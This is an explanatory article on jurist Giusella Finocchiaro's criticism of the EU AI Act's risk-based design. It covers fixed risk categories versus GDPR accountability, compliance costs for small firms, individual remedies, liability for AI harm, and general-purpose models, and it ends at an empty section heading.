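# Giusella Finocchiaro on the EU AI Act's risk-based design

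## Finocchiaro, her writings on the AI Act and how the Act sorts risks

Giusella Finocchiaro is an Italian jurist, professor of private law and of internet and AI law at the University of Bologna, and a critic of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act takes a risk-based approach, in which duties grow with the risk lawmakers assign to a use of AI: a few uses are illegal, some are legal on strict conditions, and most carry no duties. Finocchiaro does not object to the EU legislating on AI, and in *La proposta di Regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2022) she credited the European Commission's draft with being the first comprehensive model in the field. She criticizes how the Act sorts AI systems, what the sorting costs, whom it protects, and Europe's hope of exporting the law.

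Finocchiaro's career explains some of the standards by which she judges the AI Act. She chaired the electronic commerce group of UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, from 2014 to 2022, according to the Università di Bologna's profile *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*. In 1996 UNCITRAL had adopted the principle of technological neutrality, which holds that law should set the aim and leave the technical means open, and she applies that principle to the Act. She also chaired the commission that drafted, for the Italian justice ministry, the decree adapting Italian law to the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation of 2016. She constantly compares the Act with the GDPR, above all with its accountability principle, under which whoever controls the data processing chooses the safeguards and must be able to prove compliance. She founded a law firm in Milan and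 Bologna that specialises in technology law, privacy, e-commerce and electronic signatures, so she also advises clients on the kind of rules she writes about. This is relevant background to her views on compliance costs, though not a reason to discount them.

### Her texts and the version of the law behind each

Finocchiaro wrote about the Act throughout the more than three years it took to make, so it matters which version each of her writings discusses. The Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, settled its position on 6 December 2022, and the European Parliament settled its own on 14 June 2023 (Cirone, 2024). The two institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. Parliament approved the agreed text on 13 March 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 was formally adopted on 13 June, and the Act entered into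 force on 1 August 2024. Most of it was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since changed that timetable.

Her main texts, by date:

- November 2021: a talk at Ca' Foscari University in Venice on the proposal, printed with notes in *Il diritto dell'informazione e dell'informatica* 2/2022.
- Late 2022: *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2022), in the *Rivista trimestrale di diritto pubblico* 4/2022, the clearest statement of her objections to the proposal.
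- 2023: *The regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023), an article in English for the journal *AI & Society*, again on the proposal.
- 16 June 2023: *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto* (2023), a newspaper column with Federica Paolucci and Oreste Pollicino on the text that Parliament had just voted.
- 19 September 2023: *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo* (2023), a column with Pollicino, written during the final negotiations.
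- 2024: the book *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* (il Mulino), a short work for lawyers and general readers alike.
- 2025: *AI e regolamentazione risk-based* (2025), six pages in *Contratto e impresa Europa* on the final Act.

Formiche (2024), an Italian magazine, listed the book in February, a month before Parliament's vote and four months before the law's adoption. The book is nonetheless easy to mistake for a commentary on the law as passed. Scalera (2024), in a May review titled *I.A.: il “complesso di Frankenstein” e l'urgenza di regolare*, presents the book's last pages as criticism of the recently approved regulation. An agreed text dated 2 February did exist, and Osservatorio CPI's *Il nuovo regolamento europeo sull'IA*, a research note of 22 February, relied on it. But Finocchiaro can hardly have worked through that text for a book that was out, or nearly out, in the same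 month.

The objections Scalera reports from the book's closing pages match the Venice talk almost phrase for phrase, from the complaint that every business bears the same duties whatever its size to the final image of fortresses that need bridges between them. So the book most likely repeats her criticism of the proposal at the time of the political agreement, when she knew at most the outline of what the negotiators had changed. By April 2025 it had reached a third reprint, according to her own firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro. Of the texts above, only the 2025 article was certainly written after the Act was final, and in it she asks whether the regulation in fact protects European rights and values any better.

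### The classes of risk

The Act is horizontal regulation, meaning that one set of rules covers AI in every sector, instead of separate rules for health, finance and so on. This approach comes with a very wide definition of AI. The proposal defined an AI system as software that is built with any of the techniques listed in an annex (machine learning, logic-based methods, statistical methods) and produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The final Act dropped the list of techniques and defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate such outputs. It defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity.

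The banned uses are at the top. The usual example is social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them worse for it, say in a setting unrelated to the conduct that was rated. The proposal also banned the police from identifying people in public places in real time by their faces or other bodily features, except for purposes such as finding a missing child or preventing a terrorist attack. In the Venice talk, Finocchiaro warned that such exceptions, if too broad, could make the ban meaningless. The final Act keeps the ban and still has numerous exceptions, as Federico Ferri, a Bologna scholar of EU law, notes in a chapter of Schepisi, Capuano and Lattanzi's *An Introduction to Digital Data Law in the EU* (2025).

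High-risk systems are the next category below banned ones, and companies may sell them only if they meet detailed requirements. A system is high-risk if it is a product that EU safety law already requires an outside body to check, or a safety component of such a product. It is also high-risk, with some exceptions, if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as education, employment, essential services, critical infrastructure, policing, migration and the courts. A program that screens job applicants, for example, is high-risk because Annex III lists that purpose.

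Other systems have only transparency duties. A chatbot is legal without any prior check, but its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls into a residual class with no special duties, where the Act encourages companies to adopt voluntary codes of conduct. Schepisi and colleagues place most AI applications in this class.

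In her articles, Finocchiaro counts three classes of risk, because the Commission's explanation of the proposal grouped low and minimal risk together. Della Morte (2024), reviewing her book *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* under the same title, counts four when describing the Act, but the difference is only in how the classes are counted.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

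Finocchiaro observed that most of the proposal concerned high-risk systems. In her Venice talk, she goes through the duties for these systems article by article, and the final Act keeps the same basic sequence. Most of these duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. An example is a company that sells employers its own program for ranking job applicants.

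The company must first set up a risk management process that runs for the whole life of the program. It must identify the known and foreseeable risks, estimate how serious they are in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take measures against them. For the ranking program, such misuse might be an employer rejecting everyone below a certain score without opening their applications. The company must also test the program before it goes on sale, using metrics and thresholds set in advance. The proposal allowed some risk to remain, as long as it was acceptable and the company told its customers about it.

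The company must also document how it collected, labelled and cleaned the data it used to train and test the program, and check the data for bias and gaps. The proposal required data sets to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. Personnel records are unlikely to meet that standard, and the final Act requires data sets to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible".

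Before the launch the company must also write technical documentation that shows how the program meets each requirement, in enough detail for the authorities to check. The program has to log events automatically so that someone can later trace how it worked in a given case. Employers must receive instructions that state its purpose, how accurate it is and when it is likely to go wrong.

The company must build the program so that a person can supervise it effectively. Under the proposal, that person needs to understand the program's limits, interpret its output correctly, and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust an answer because it came from a machine. The program must also reach and maintain a suitable level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Cybersecurity includes protection against attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training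 data, and inputs designed to make the model err.

Before a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the requirements. An outside body may have to take part when the AI is inside a product such as a medical device, but the company assesses the ranking program itself. If the program passes, the company signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking, which toys and electrical appliances also carry in Europe. It must also enter the program in a public EU database and have a quality management system, a set of written policies and procedures that covers everything from design to record-keeping. The proposal let providers scale that system to the size of their organisation, although Finocchiaro complains that the duties ignore size.

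The Act's articles give few figures for how accurate or robust an AI system must be. Technical standards are to supply that detail, and Finocchiaro pointed out that the EU legislator is thus giving considerable rule-making power to the bodies that write them.

After the sale, the company must run a monitoring system that collects and analyses data on how the program performs for customers. If the program turns out to breach the rules, the company must correct, withdraw or recall it. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened.

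Importers and distributors have lighter duties, mainly to check that the provider has met its own duties. The employer, whom the proposal called the user and the final Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, monitor the program and stop using it if it appears dangerous. Under the proposal, an employer who put its own name on the program, changed its purpose or substantially modified it became a provider and took on all of a provider's duties.

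The final Act has 113 articles, compared with 85 in the proposal. Its main additions are rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots; further bans, for example on building face databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet; a right to complain to a national authority; an AI Office inside the Commission; and a duty on certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it. In their September 2023 column, Finocchiaro and Pollicino mention that they were among more than 120 professors who had signed an appeal for such an assessment.

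Finocchiaro made her main objections before these additions, when the Act was still a proposal. She objected that the legislator decides which systems are risky and how to handle the risk, using rigid categories based on the AI of the time, whereas the GDPR leaves that judgement to whoever runs the processing. She argued that the resulting paperwork would burden small firms, start-ups and researchers far more than large companies, and that individuals would gain no new means of defending their rights. She also warned that Europe risks isolating itself if it builds its own model without working on common rules with other parts of the world.

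## Who decides what is risky: fixed categories and general-purpose models

Finocchiaro's case against fixed categories begins with the definition of AI. In *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, which discusses the 2021 proposal, she prefers the mathematician Alan Turing's old test, which she paraphrases as getting computers to do things that take intelligence when people do them. By that test, almost any process could count as AI. The proposal's definition was not much narrower, since its annex of techniques included ordinary statistics. The proposal applied one set of rules to this whole field. Because the Commission was not filling a particular gap in the law, the rules had to suit both hospitals and banks, as well as systems that nobody had built yet.

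Within that framework, the legislator, not the company, decides which systems are high-risk and how to deal with the risk. Systems developed later have to fit categories drawn up in 2021, so Finocchiaro concludes that future AI will be judged by the AI that existed when the law was written. The final Act keeps this arrangement. Baldini (2025), in *I confini del diritto dell’Unione nella regolazione dell’IA*, describes it as a horizontal law that classifies risk in advance.

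### The comparison with the GDPR

The GDPR is also risk-based, and Finocchiaro thinks it is better designed. Its accountability principle requires the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to process personal data, to assess the risk and choose the safeguards. If the processing changes, the controller must reassess the risk, but nobody needs to amend the law. In the Venice talk, Finocchiaro said that data protection law had once made the mistake she saw in the proposal, imposing the same measures on everyone, and that accountability corrected it. Under the older approach, an annex to Italy's 2003 privacy code required passwords of at least eight characters. Italy repealed that annex in 2018 when it adapted its law to the GDPR.

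Dunn and De Gregorio drew the same contrast in more neutral terms in *The Ambiguous Risk-Based Approach of the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022). They call the GDPR bottom-up because companies assess the risk, and the AI Act proposal top-down because the legislator does. They found that the proposal left companies little or no discretion over the classification. They place the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in between because the law sorts platforms into four tiers, but the largest ones assess their own risks and choose their own remedies. They nonetheless see proportionality as the common aim of all three laws, meaning that duties should fit the danger and not overburden anyone.

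The proposal was more proportionate than Finocchiaro suggested in Venice, when she said it treated all AI applications in essentially the same way. It imposed no duties for a spam filter and a long list of them for a program that decides who gets into a university. Her complaint makes more sense inside the high-risk class, where a tool for screening job applicants and a safety component in a gas network had to meet the same requirements. Even there, as she noted, providers had to take the system's purpose into account. They also chose the measures against each risk and judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable. The legislator therefore decided who had to manage risk, and under which headings, but left much of the managing to the company.

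The GDPR is less bottom-up than her contrast suggests. It requires a written impact assessment for certain kinds of processing, regardless of how risky the controller thinks they are, and it restricts important decisions made by a machine alone. Accountability also presupposes, in her words, that the controller is in the best position to assess the risk. That is plausible for a shop with its own customer database, but much less so for an employer who buys an AI tool and has no idea what data the developer trained it on. The AI Act puts most duties on the provider, who knows what data was used.

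### Fear, control and technological neutrality

Finocchiaro thinks lawmakers write such rules out of fear. Because the results of machine learning are hard to predict, people draw on science fiction, in which machines decide for themselves and turn on humans. In her account, a frightened legislator wants to control everything and so writes very detailed rules, which describe AI as it is at that moment. Her evidence is a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics. In it, Parliament reprinted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics and said that they should bind designers, manufacturers and users, since nobody can translate the laws into machine code.

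Scalera reports that her 2024 book returns to the theme, calling it the "Frankenstein complex", and also criticises the vocabulary people use for AI. They call a chatbot an oracle, its errors hallucinations, and the phrases that get round its restrictions incantations. Finocchiaro thinks this language misleads lawyers in particular, because it suggests that there is someone inside the software and so leads to debate about whether AI should be a legal person. In her view, this complicates the law without settling who pays for damage.

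She argues that all this detail makes the Act less technologically neutral. She illustrates the principle with the EU's 2014 regulation on electronic identification. Its definition of an electronic signature is neutral because it fits any technology that does the job, but its definition of a "qualified" signature depends on a predetermined level of security and so is not neutral.

The psychological explanation is hard to prove and probably too simple. The 2017 resolution came from Parliament, but the Commission wrote the proposal four years later and left out the resolution's idea of legal personality for robots. Finocchiaro herself records that the dangers the Commission cited were opacity, bias, a degree of unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. These dangers are real. In 2018, for example, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting program after finding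 that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

The neutrality objection is stronger, at least against the proposal, which listed techniques in its definition of AI. The final Act dropped that list. Annex III names purposes, such as recruitment, rather than techniques, which is roughly what neutrality requires. Many of the high-risk requirements state an aim, such as an appropriate level of accuracy, and leave the method open, but others, such as automatic logging, prescribe a means.

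### The alternative from the 2019 workshop

Finocchiaro reports an alternative approach rather than proposing a rival statute. It comes from a workshop that UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute for the unification of private law, held in Rome in May 2019. The workshop ended with recommendations to adapt existing law to the new technologies and to add a few simple rules, in limited fields, that would help the technologies develop. Liability for damage caused by AI was one of the few fields where participants wanted new rules. Finocchiaro suggests that similar reasoning could apply to health care, the courts, copyright and the algorithms that public bodies use.

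The September 2023 column by Finocchiaro and Pollicino gives an example of existing law working well. In the Quoine case in Singapore, trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the platform cancelled the trades. The courts applied ordinary contract law and held the platform to the trades. Finocchiaro and Pollicino write that a contract is a contract even if an AI system concludes it. They want new legal models only for authorship, liability and the use of personal data.

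Quoine suits their argument because both parties were traders with lawyers, and each knew exactly what had happened. A rejected job applicant usually does not know that a program ranked her, let alone why it ranked her low. UNCITRAL and UNIDROIT work on private and commercial law, where the main aim is to remove obstacles to trade, and it is not obvious that their approach suits a law meant to protect people who never see the system. The Commission had considered separate rules for individual sectors before it chose the horizontal approach. Finocchiaro's articles do not set out what a sectoral law on recruitment, for example, would contain, so it is hard to tell whether it would be less rigid.

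### One program under three sets of rules

Suppose a start-up sells a supermarket chain a program that scores CVs and ranks applicants for jobs.

Under the GDPR the supermarket is normally the controller. It will almost certainly have to write an impact assessment, because the program evaluates people systematically and the scores affect who gets a job. The supermarket decides what goes into the assessment. It might strip out names and photographs, compare the scores of men and women every month, and have a recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs. It must be able to justify these choices to the data protection authority. Applicants rejected on the score alone can generally demand that a human review the decision. The start-up has lighter duties unless it uses the applicants' data for its own purposes, such as training its next model, which would make it a controller too.

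The 2021 proposal moved most of the burden to the start-up. Annex III listed AI for recruiting or selecting people, so the start-up's product was high-risk whether it was a neural network or a simple statistical filter, and whether it ranked candidates for a bank's board or for a summer job. The start-up had no procedure for showing that its product was harmless. Finocchiaro objected to this rigidity, reasonably, since the proposal's definition of AI was broad enough to include simple statistics.

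The final Act still lists recruitment in Annex III, but Article 6(3) now contains exceptions. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which can be the case in four situations:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs into a uniform format;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done, for example by polishing the wording of a finished assessment;
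- it looks for patterns or deviations in earlier human decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The provider makes this judgement itself. Under the text adopted in 2024, it must document its reasons before selling the system and register the system in the EU database. This adds a small element of accountability to a top-down law, but it came after Finocchiaro had made her main criticisms.

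The start-up in the example does not benefit from this exemption, however, because Article 6(3) ends with a rule that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including to predict performance at work. Ranking applicants by their CVs fits that definition. The final Act therefore treats the ranking program as high-risk, whoever the employer is, but not the CV formatter. That distinction seems reasonable, since the ranking can decide who gets an interview.

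### What speaks for a fixed list

A start-up can check whether Annex III lists its intended use as high-risk before it begins development, which helps a firm without a legal department. Under a pure accountability rule, it would have to assess the risk itself and might learn years later that the authority disagreed. Finocchiaro presents flexibility as a benefit to small companies, but flexible rules are also expensive to interpret.

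Another weakness of self-assessment is that the company judging the risk earns money from the product, while the applicants bear the harm. In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) argue that AI regulation has relied too much on reacting after the event, and that this has failed to prevent foreseeable harm to vulnerable people. They want developers to justify high-risk systems in advance. The same concern applies to Article 6(3). Parliament's 2023 text would have required providers to notify an authority, which would then have had three months to object. The adopted version requires only documentation and registration, although authorities can later reclassify a system and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

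Finocchiaro concedes in *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale* that the 2021 proposal provided for updating the risk classes, and she expects updates to be inevitable. Under Article 7, the Commission can amend Annex III by a delegated act. This is faster than passing new legislation, though Parliament or the Council can block it. The proposal let the Commission only add uses, while the final Act also lets it modify and remove them and requires it to review the need for changes every year. But the Commission can add a use only within the areas that Annex III already covers, and only if the danger is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. It could therefore add a dangerous new use in recruitment fairly quickly, but a use outside the existing areas would require a new law.

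How much this matters depends on whether one expects surprises within the familiar areas or outside them. Claudio Novelli, a legal philosopher, and several co-authors have proposed a finer method, borrowed from the study of climate risk, that judges risk by scenario. They ask what could go wrong in a given setting, who is exposed, how vulnerable those people are and what protections already exist. A ranking program would then count as more dangerous at the only large employer in a poor region than at one firm among hundreds. This addresses Finocchiaro's complaint about undifferentiated rules, but it means more work for everyone and less certainty beforehand. Ebers (2024) argues in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that regulating AI by risk is right, but that important parts of the adopted Act do not really do so, and that much of this can be repaired in how the EU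 applies it.

### General-purpose models

Before the law was finished, general-purpose AI models brought an unexpected problem from outside the familiar areas. The 2021 proposal had no rules for them. It classified a system by its intended purpose, but a model that drafts letters, writes code and summarises CVs has no single purpose. The developer of a chatbot would have had no high-risk duties as long as it did not market the product for a listed use. A supermarket that pasted its applicants' CVs into the chatbot and asked for a ranking might have had none either, because a user who changed a system's purpose became a provider only if the system was already high-risk. The final Act closes that gap by extending the rule to systems, including general-purpose ones, that become high-risk through the change.

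ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 made the omission obvious, but some governments had noticed it earlier. The Council's position, adopted six days after the release, contained provisions on general-purpose AI that diplomats had negotiated beforehand. Parliament added duties for "foundation models" in June 2023. That autumn France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for such models and argued that the Act should regulate uses of AI, not the technology. By contrast, a group of AI scientists published an open letter, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, calling for rules on large generative models.

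Under Chapter V of the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act relaxes some of these duties for open-source models. Providers have further duties if their models pose systemic risk, meaning that the models' capabilities could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A provider may try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold.

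This history is the best evidence for Finocchiaro's rigidity argument. Within two years of the proposal, the most important development in the field fell outside its categories. The power to amend Annex III would not have helped much, because it lets the Commission add uses in listed areas but not write a new chapter on general-purpose models. If the EU had adopted the proposal quickly, it would have needed a second law almost immediately.

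The repair is closer to her own preferences than the rest of the Act. The law picks out the models with systemic risk, but their providers must then evaluate them, identify the systemic risks and choose measures to reduce them. This resembles the mixed design Dunn and De Gregorio found in the Digital Services Act. The threshold, however, is a predetermined technical level, like the one in her example of the qualified signature, and it measures only one of the factors that determine what a model can do. Developers who find better training methods can reach the same ability with fewer operations. The neutrality objection could therefore be raised again against Chapter V, although this is an application of her principle and not something she wrote.

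Her writing on these models is scattered and mostly predates Chapter V. In the June 2023 column, Finocchiaro and colleagues welcomed Parliament's transparency requirements for foundation models and its division of responsibility between deployers and the suppliers of general services. They also praised Parliament for recognising that one can fully assess an AI system's risks only with a clear use in view. Taken strictly, that principle fits badly with duties that apply to a model before anyone knows its use. But one sentence written six months before the political agreement is too little to count as an objection to Chapter V.

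In September, Finocchiaro and Pollicino discussed ChatGPT as a problem for existing branches of law. They wrote that individual consent is not a realistic basis for feeding personal data to AI, and that the ChatGPT case had made other grounds in the GDPR relevant, such as legitimate interest. They did not discuss separate duties for general-purpose models. In Scalera's account of the 2024 book, ChatGPT is an example of misleading language, and the criticism of the Act concerns the classes of risk.

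In the abstract of her 2025 article on the final Act, Finocchiaro describes the risk-based model as partly a way to cope with not yet knowing exactly what AI is or how it will evolve. In 2021 she had used the same uncertainty to argue against fixed categories. She adds that the article will discuss the problems the model raises, but the abstract does not mention general-purpose models. Neither the abstract, nor the columns, nor Scalera's review of the book contains a position for or against Chapter V.

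## What the rules cost companies and what they give individuals

Finocchiaro also suspects that the Act will add bureaucracy to the European AI market without better protecting anyone's rights. Scalera reports this warning from Finocchiaro's 2024 book, but Finocchiaro had already raised both concerns in her articles on the 2021 proposal.

### The price of compliance

In *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale*, Finocchiaro writes that the proposed AI Act would make companies produce plans, certificates, notifications, documentation and markings. She writes that the cost will fall on firms whatever their size and whatever they use AI for. She presumes that large companies will cope, but sees a serious risk for start-ups, small firms and researchers, whom she considers typical of Italy.

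Finocchiaro gives no figures, but the Commission did in its impact assessment for the proposal. For an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, it estimated that the provider would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verifying compliance, in total 5% to 9% of the system's value. The company using the system would spend a further €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

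In the supporting study, the think tank CEPS and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone estimated much higher costs. They put the work on data, documentation, user information, human oversight and accuracy at about €29,000 a year for one system, or 17% of the same €170,000. The Commission's figure is lower because the Commission assumed that careful developers already do part of this work and counted human oversight as the user's expense. The study also estimated that a quality management system would cost a company that has none €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. All of these costs are modelled, since no company had yet complied with the rules.

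The quality management system is the best support for Finocchiaro's claim that the burden is heavier for small firms. Its cost depends little on how many products a company sells, so a manufacturer with forty AI products can spread it, while a start-up with one might pay more for the quality system than for the product. The think tank Center for Data Innovation calculated in 2021 that a small firm with one high-risk AI system could pay up to €400,000. CEPS researchers objected that this treated the most expensive case as normal, since many firms already have a quality system. The Commission also expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk, and if that is right, most start-ups would pay almost nothing. Finocchiaro is probably right that small firms carry a heavier burden, but the estimates do not show how many of them it would seriously hurt.

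### Relief for small firms

The proposal made some allowance for company size. Annex III exempted credit-scoring systems that small providers built for their own use, as Finocchiaro notes in a footnote to the Venice talk, but the final Act dropped this exception. The proposal also required lower conformity assessment fees for small providers, though in a footnote to the later article she doubts that this helps. She had a point, because providers pay a fee only when an outside body does the assessment, and for most uses in Annex III they assess their own systems. A start-up selling a program that ranks job applicants, for example, saves nothing from the lower fees, which Article 62 of the final Act keeps.

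Regulatory sandboxes are more useful, though only to the firms admitted to them. In a sandbox, a company develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan, before putting it on the market. Finocchiaro complained that the proposal left sandboxes and support for small firms to the member states. Article 57 of the final Act requires every member state to have at least one sandbox, alone or with others. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. If participants follow the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine them for breaking the Act, though they remain liable for any damage they cause. They can also use the authority's final report as evidence in the conformity assessment.

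Article 63 lets microenterprises meet some of the quality management requirements, the most expensive item, in a simplified way. These are firms with fewer than ten employees and at most €2 million in turnover or assets, and they qualify only if they have no larger partner or parent company. Every other requirement still applies to them. A start-up with twelve employees does not qualify, although Article 11 lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified form for the technical documentation.

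The Act gives small and medium-sized firms generous relief on fines. For most breaches, Article 99 sets the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For these smaller firms it is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million risks a fine of at most €60,000. This relief does not reduce the cost of complying with the Act.

Researchers fare best under the final Act. It exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, and it does not regulate most research and testing before a product reaches the market. Finocchiaro's worry about researchers therefore applies mainly to academics who start companies.

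### Who writes the technical rules

If a provider follows the EU's harmonised technical standards, its system is presumed to meet the AI Act requirements that those standards cover. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC are writing the standards. Finocchiaro objects that the EU cannot claim to protect fundamental rights, let alone set an example to the world, with a certification whose technical rules it leaves to such bodies.

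Finocchiaro's objection is strongest where a technical choice is also a political one. Suppose a hiring program makes more mistakes about women than about men. Engineers cannot decide how large a difference is acceptable just by measuring it more carefully. Rejected applicants do not sit on the standards committees, but large companies can afford to send staff to them for years. Under Article 62, member states must help small firms take part, which is a modest remedy.

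For a small firm, though, following a good standard costs less than paying lawyers to interpret what "appropriate" accuracy means. The Commission requested the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and companies faced the prospect of having to meet detailed duties without standards specifying how.

### What a person can do

Finocchiaro complained in 2022 that the proposal protected people only through general and abstract safeguards, namely the bans and risk management. It gave them no new means of enforcing their rights, individually or through an organisation. They would have to rely mostly on the GDPR, which gives them rights to see their data, have it erased and move it elsewhere. This was a fair description of the proposal, which did not even let an affected person complain to an authority.

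By June 2023 Finocchiaro was commenting on Parliament's amended text. In a column, she and her colleagues welcomed a recital inviting deployers to give people ways of asserting their rights, but pointed out that it did not say how. They feared that each company would invent its own procedure, leaving people with uneven protection and private firms with too much power and responsibility. Their criticism of the recital was sound, but the column does not mention that the same text gave people the right to complain to a national authority, to take that authority to court, and to receive an explanation. Only the rights to complain and to receive an explanation survived the negotiations.

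Article 85 of the final Act lets anyone with grounds to believe that somebody has broken the Act complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale. The complainant need not be a victim. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle the complainant to a decision or to compensation. The GDPR gives complainants stronger rights. A data protection authority must tell them the outcome of their complaint, and they can take the authority to court if it does nothing.

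A second set of authorities, under Article 77, protects fundamental rights and can demand the documentation of high-risk systems. Sacchetto and Carrer (2026), in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI*, treat how the two sets of authorities work together as the cornerstone of the Act's accountability framework. They also report that Italy had not officially sent the Commission its list of rights authorities, due on 2 November 2024. Federica Paolucci, Finocchiaro's co-author on the 2023 column, has criticised the same failure. An Italian who complains may therefore find that part of the enforcement system is not in place.

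Article 86 comes closest to the new tool that Finocchiaro said was lacking. It lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that used a high-risk system listed in Annex III to reach a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. It must also tell people that it is using such a system on them, so a rejected applicant would at least know that AI was involved.

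The AI Act's right to an explanation applies even when a human made the final decision, unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But it covers only Annex III systems, except those used in critical infrastructure, and only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice brought the GDPR closer to the AI Act by ruling, in a case about an Austrian credit check, that the GDPR entitles people to an explanation of how an automated decision used their data. An explanation does not provide a remedy by itself, so an applicant who learns that a program lowered her score because of a career break still has to bring her own discrimination claim.

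A provision in the final Act adds it to the list of EU laws that consumer associations can enforce through collective actions. This helps customers whom a bank's AI has treated unlawfully, but probably not job applicants, because they are not acting as consumers.

### The professors' appeal

The final Act includes another safeguard, the impact assessment that Finocchiaro and other professors requested in their appeal of September 2023. Malgieri, Mantelero and Tiani (2023) published the letter in *Norma UE su AI, appello urgente per una solida valutazione d'impatto* with about a hundred signatories, including Finocchiaro, and Studio Legale Finocchiaro posted about it on its blog. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported more than 150 signatories by the end of the month.

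In the letter, the professors urged negotiators to keep and strengthen Parliament's requirement that public and private bodies assess how a high-risk system would affect fundamental rights. They wanted clear criteria, meaningful public summaries, participation by the people affected, and a role for public authorities. They also asked that the assessment fit with those companies already do under other laws, to save time and money, and that each party's share of the work reflect the risk it creates and its power to manage that risk.

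Finocchiaro's objection to paperwork is consistent with asking for another assessment, because a company can fill in fewer forms about a product and still think more about the people it uses the product on. Under the letter's proposal, the organisation that knows how it will use the system would make the judgement, much as under the GDPR.

Article 27 gave the signatories about half of what they wanted. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott, 2025) lists the deployers it covers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. They must carry out an assessment that describes who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong and what they will do about it, and notify the authority of the results. Public bodies must also enter a summary in the EU database. But deployers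 have no duty to consult the people affected, and an ordinary private employer does not have to do the assessment, even for a program that decides who gets an interview.

### Who pays for the damage

Finocchiaro considers liability the most delicate substantive question, one that the proposal postponed. Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics had asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for the harm they cause. Finocchiaro rejects this on practical grounds. An AI system owns nothing, so an injured person could collect nothing from it. Lawmakers could set money aside for victims in the system's name, but they could just as well set it aside without making the system a person.

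She does not think that legal personality must depend on consciousness or a similar trait. Companies are legal persons, and she accepts that this fiction is useful because it simplifies complicated relationships. She sees no such benefit for AI, and the law would still have to decide whether the developer, the business using the system, an insurer or the victim bears the loss. She wants a general model for deciding this directly, by allocating risk instead of looking for fault. In Scalera's account of the book, one option is to make whoever benefits most from the system responsible for preventing the harm.

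The Commission took a different approach in its proposed AI Liability Directive of September 2022. Victims would still have had to show fault. To help those who cannot see how the software works, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the harmful output. Finocchiaro found the proposal too timid because it harmonised only the rules on proof and left the rest to each country. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

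The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 remains at EU level, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable without fault if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property or the loss of private data. Courts can order disclosure and can presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

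The directive comes close to what Finocchiaro asked for when a faulty diagnostic program injures a patient, because the manufacturer is liable even if no one was careless. It does much less about the harms she worried about most. Discrimination, a breach of privacy and purely financial loss are not by themselves grounds for a claim, and the directive does not usually cover a business that merely used the product badly. National law, the GDPR and anti-discrimination law govern those cases, so the general model she wanted does not exist.

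### Simplification and the Digital Omnibus

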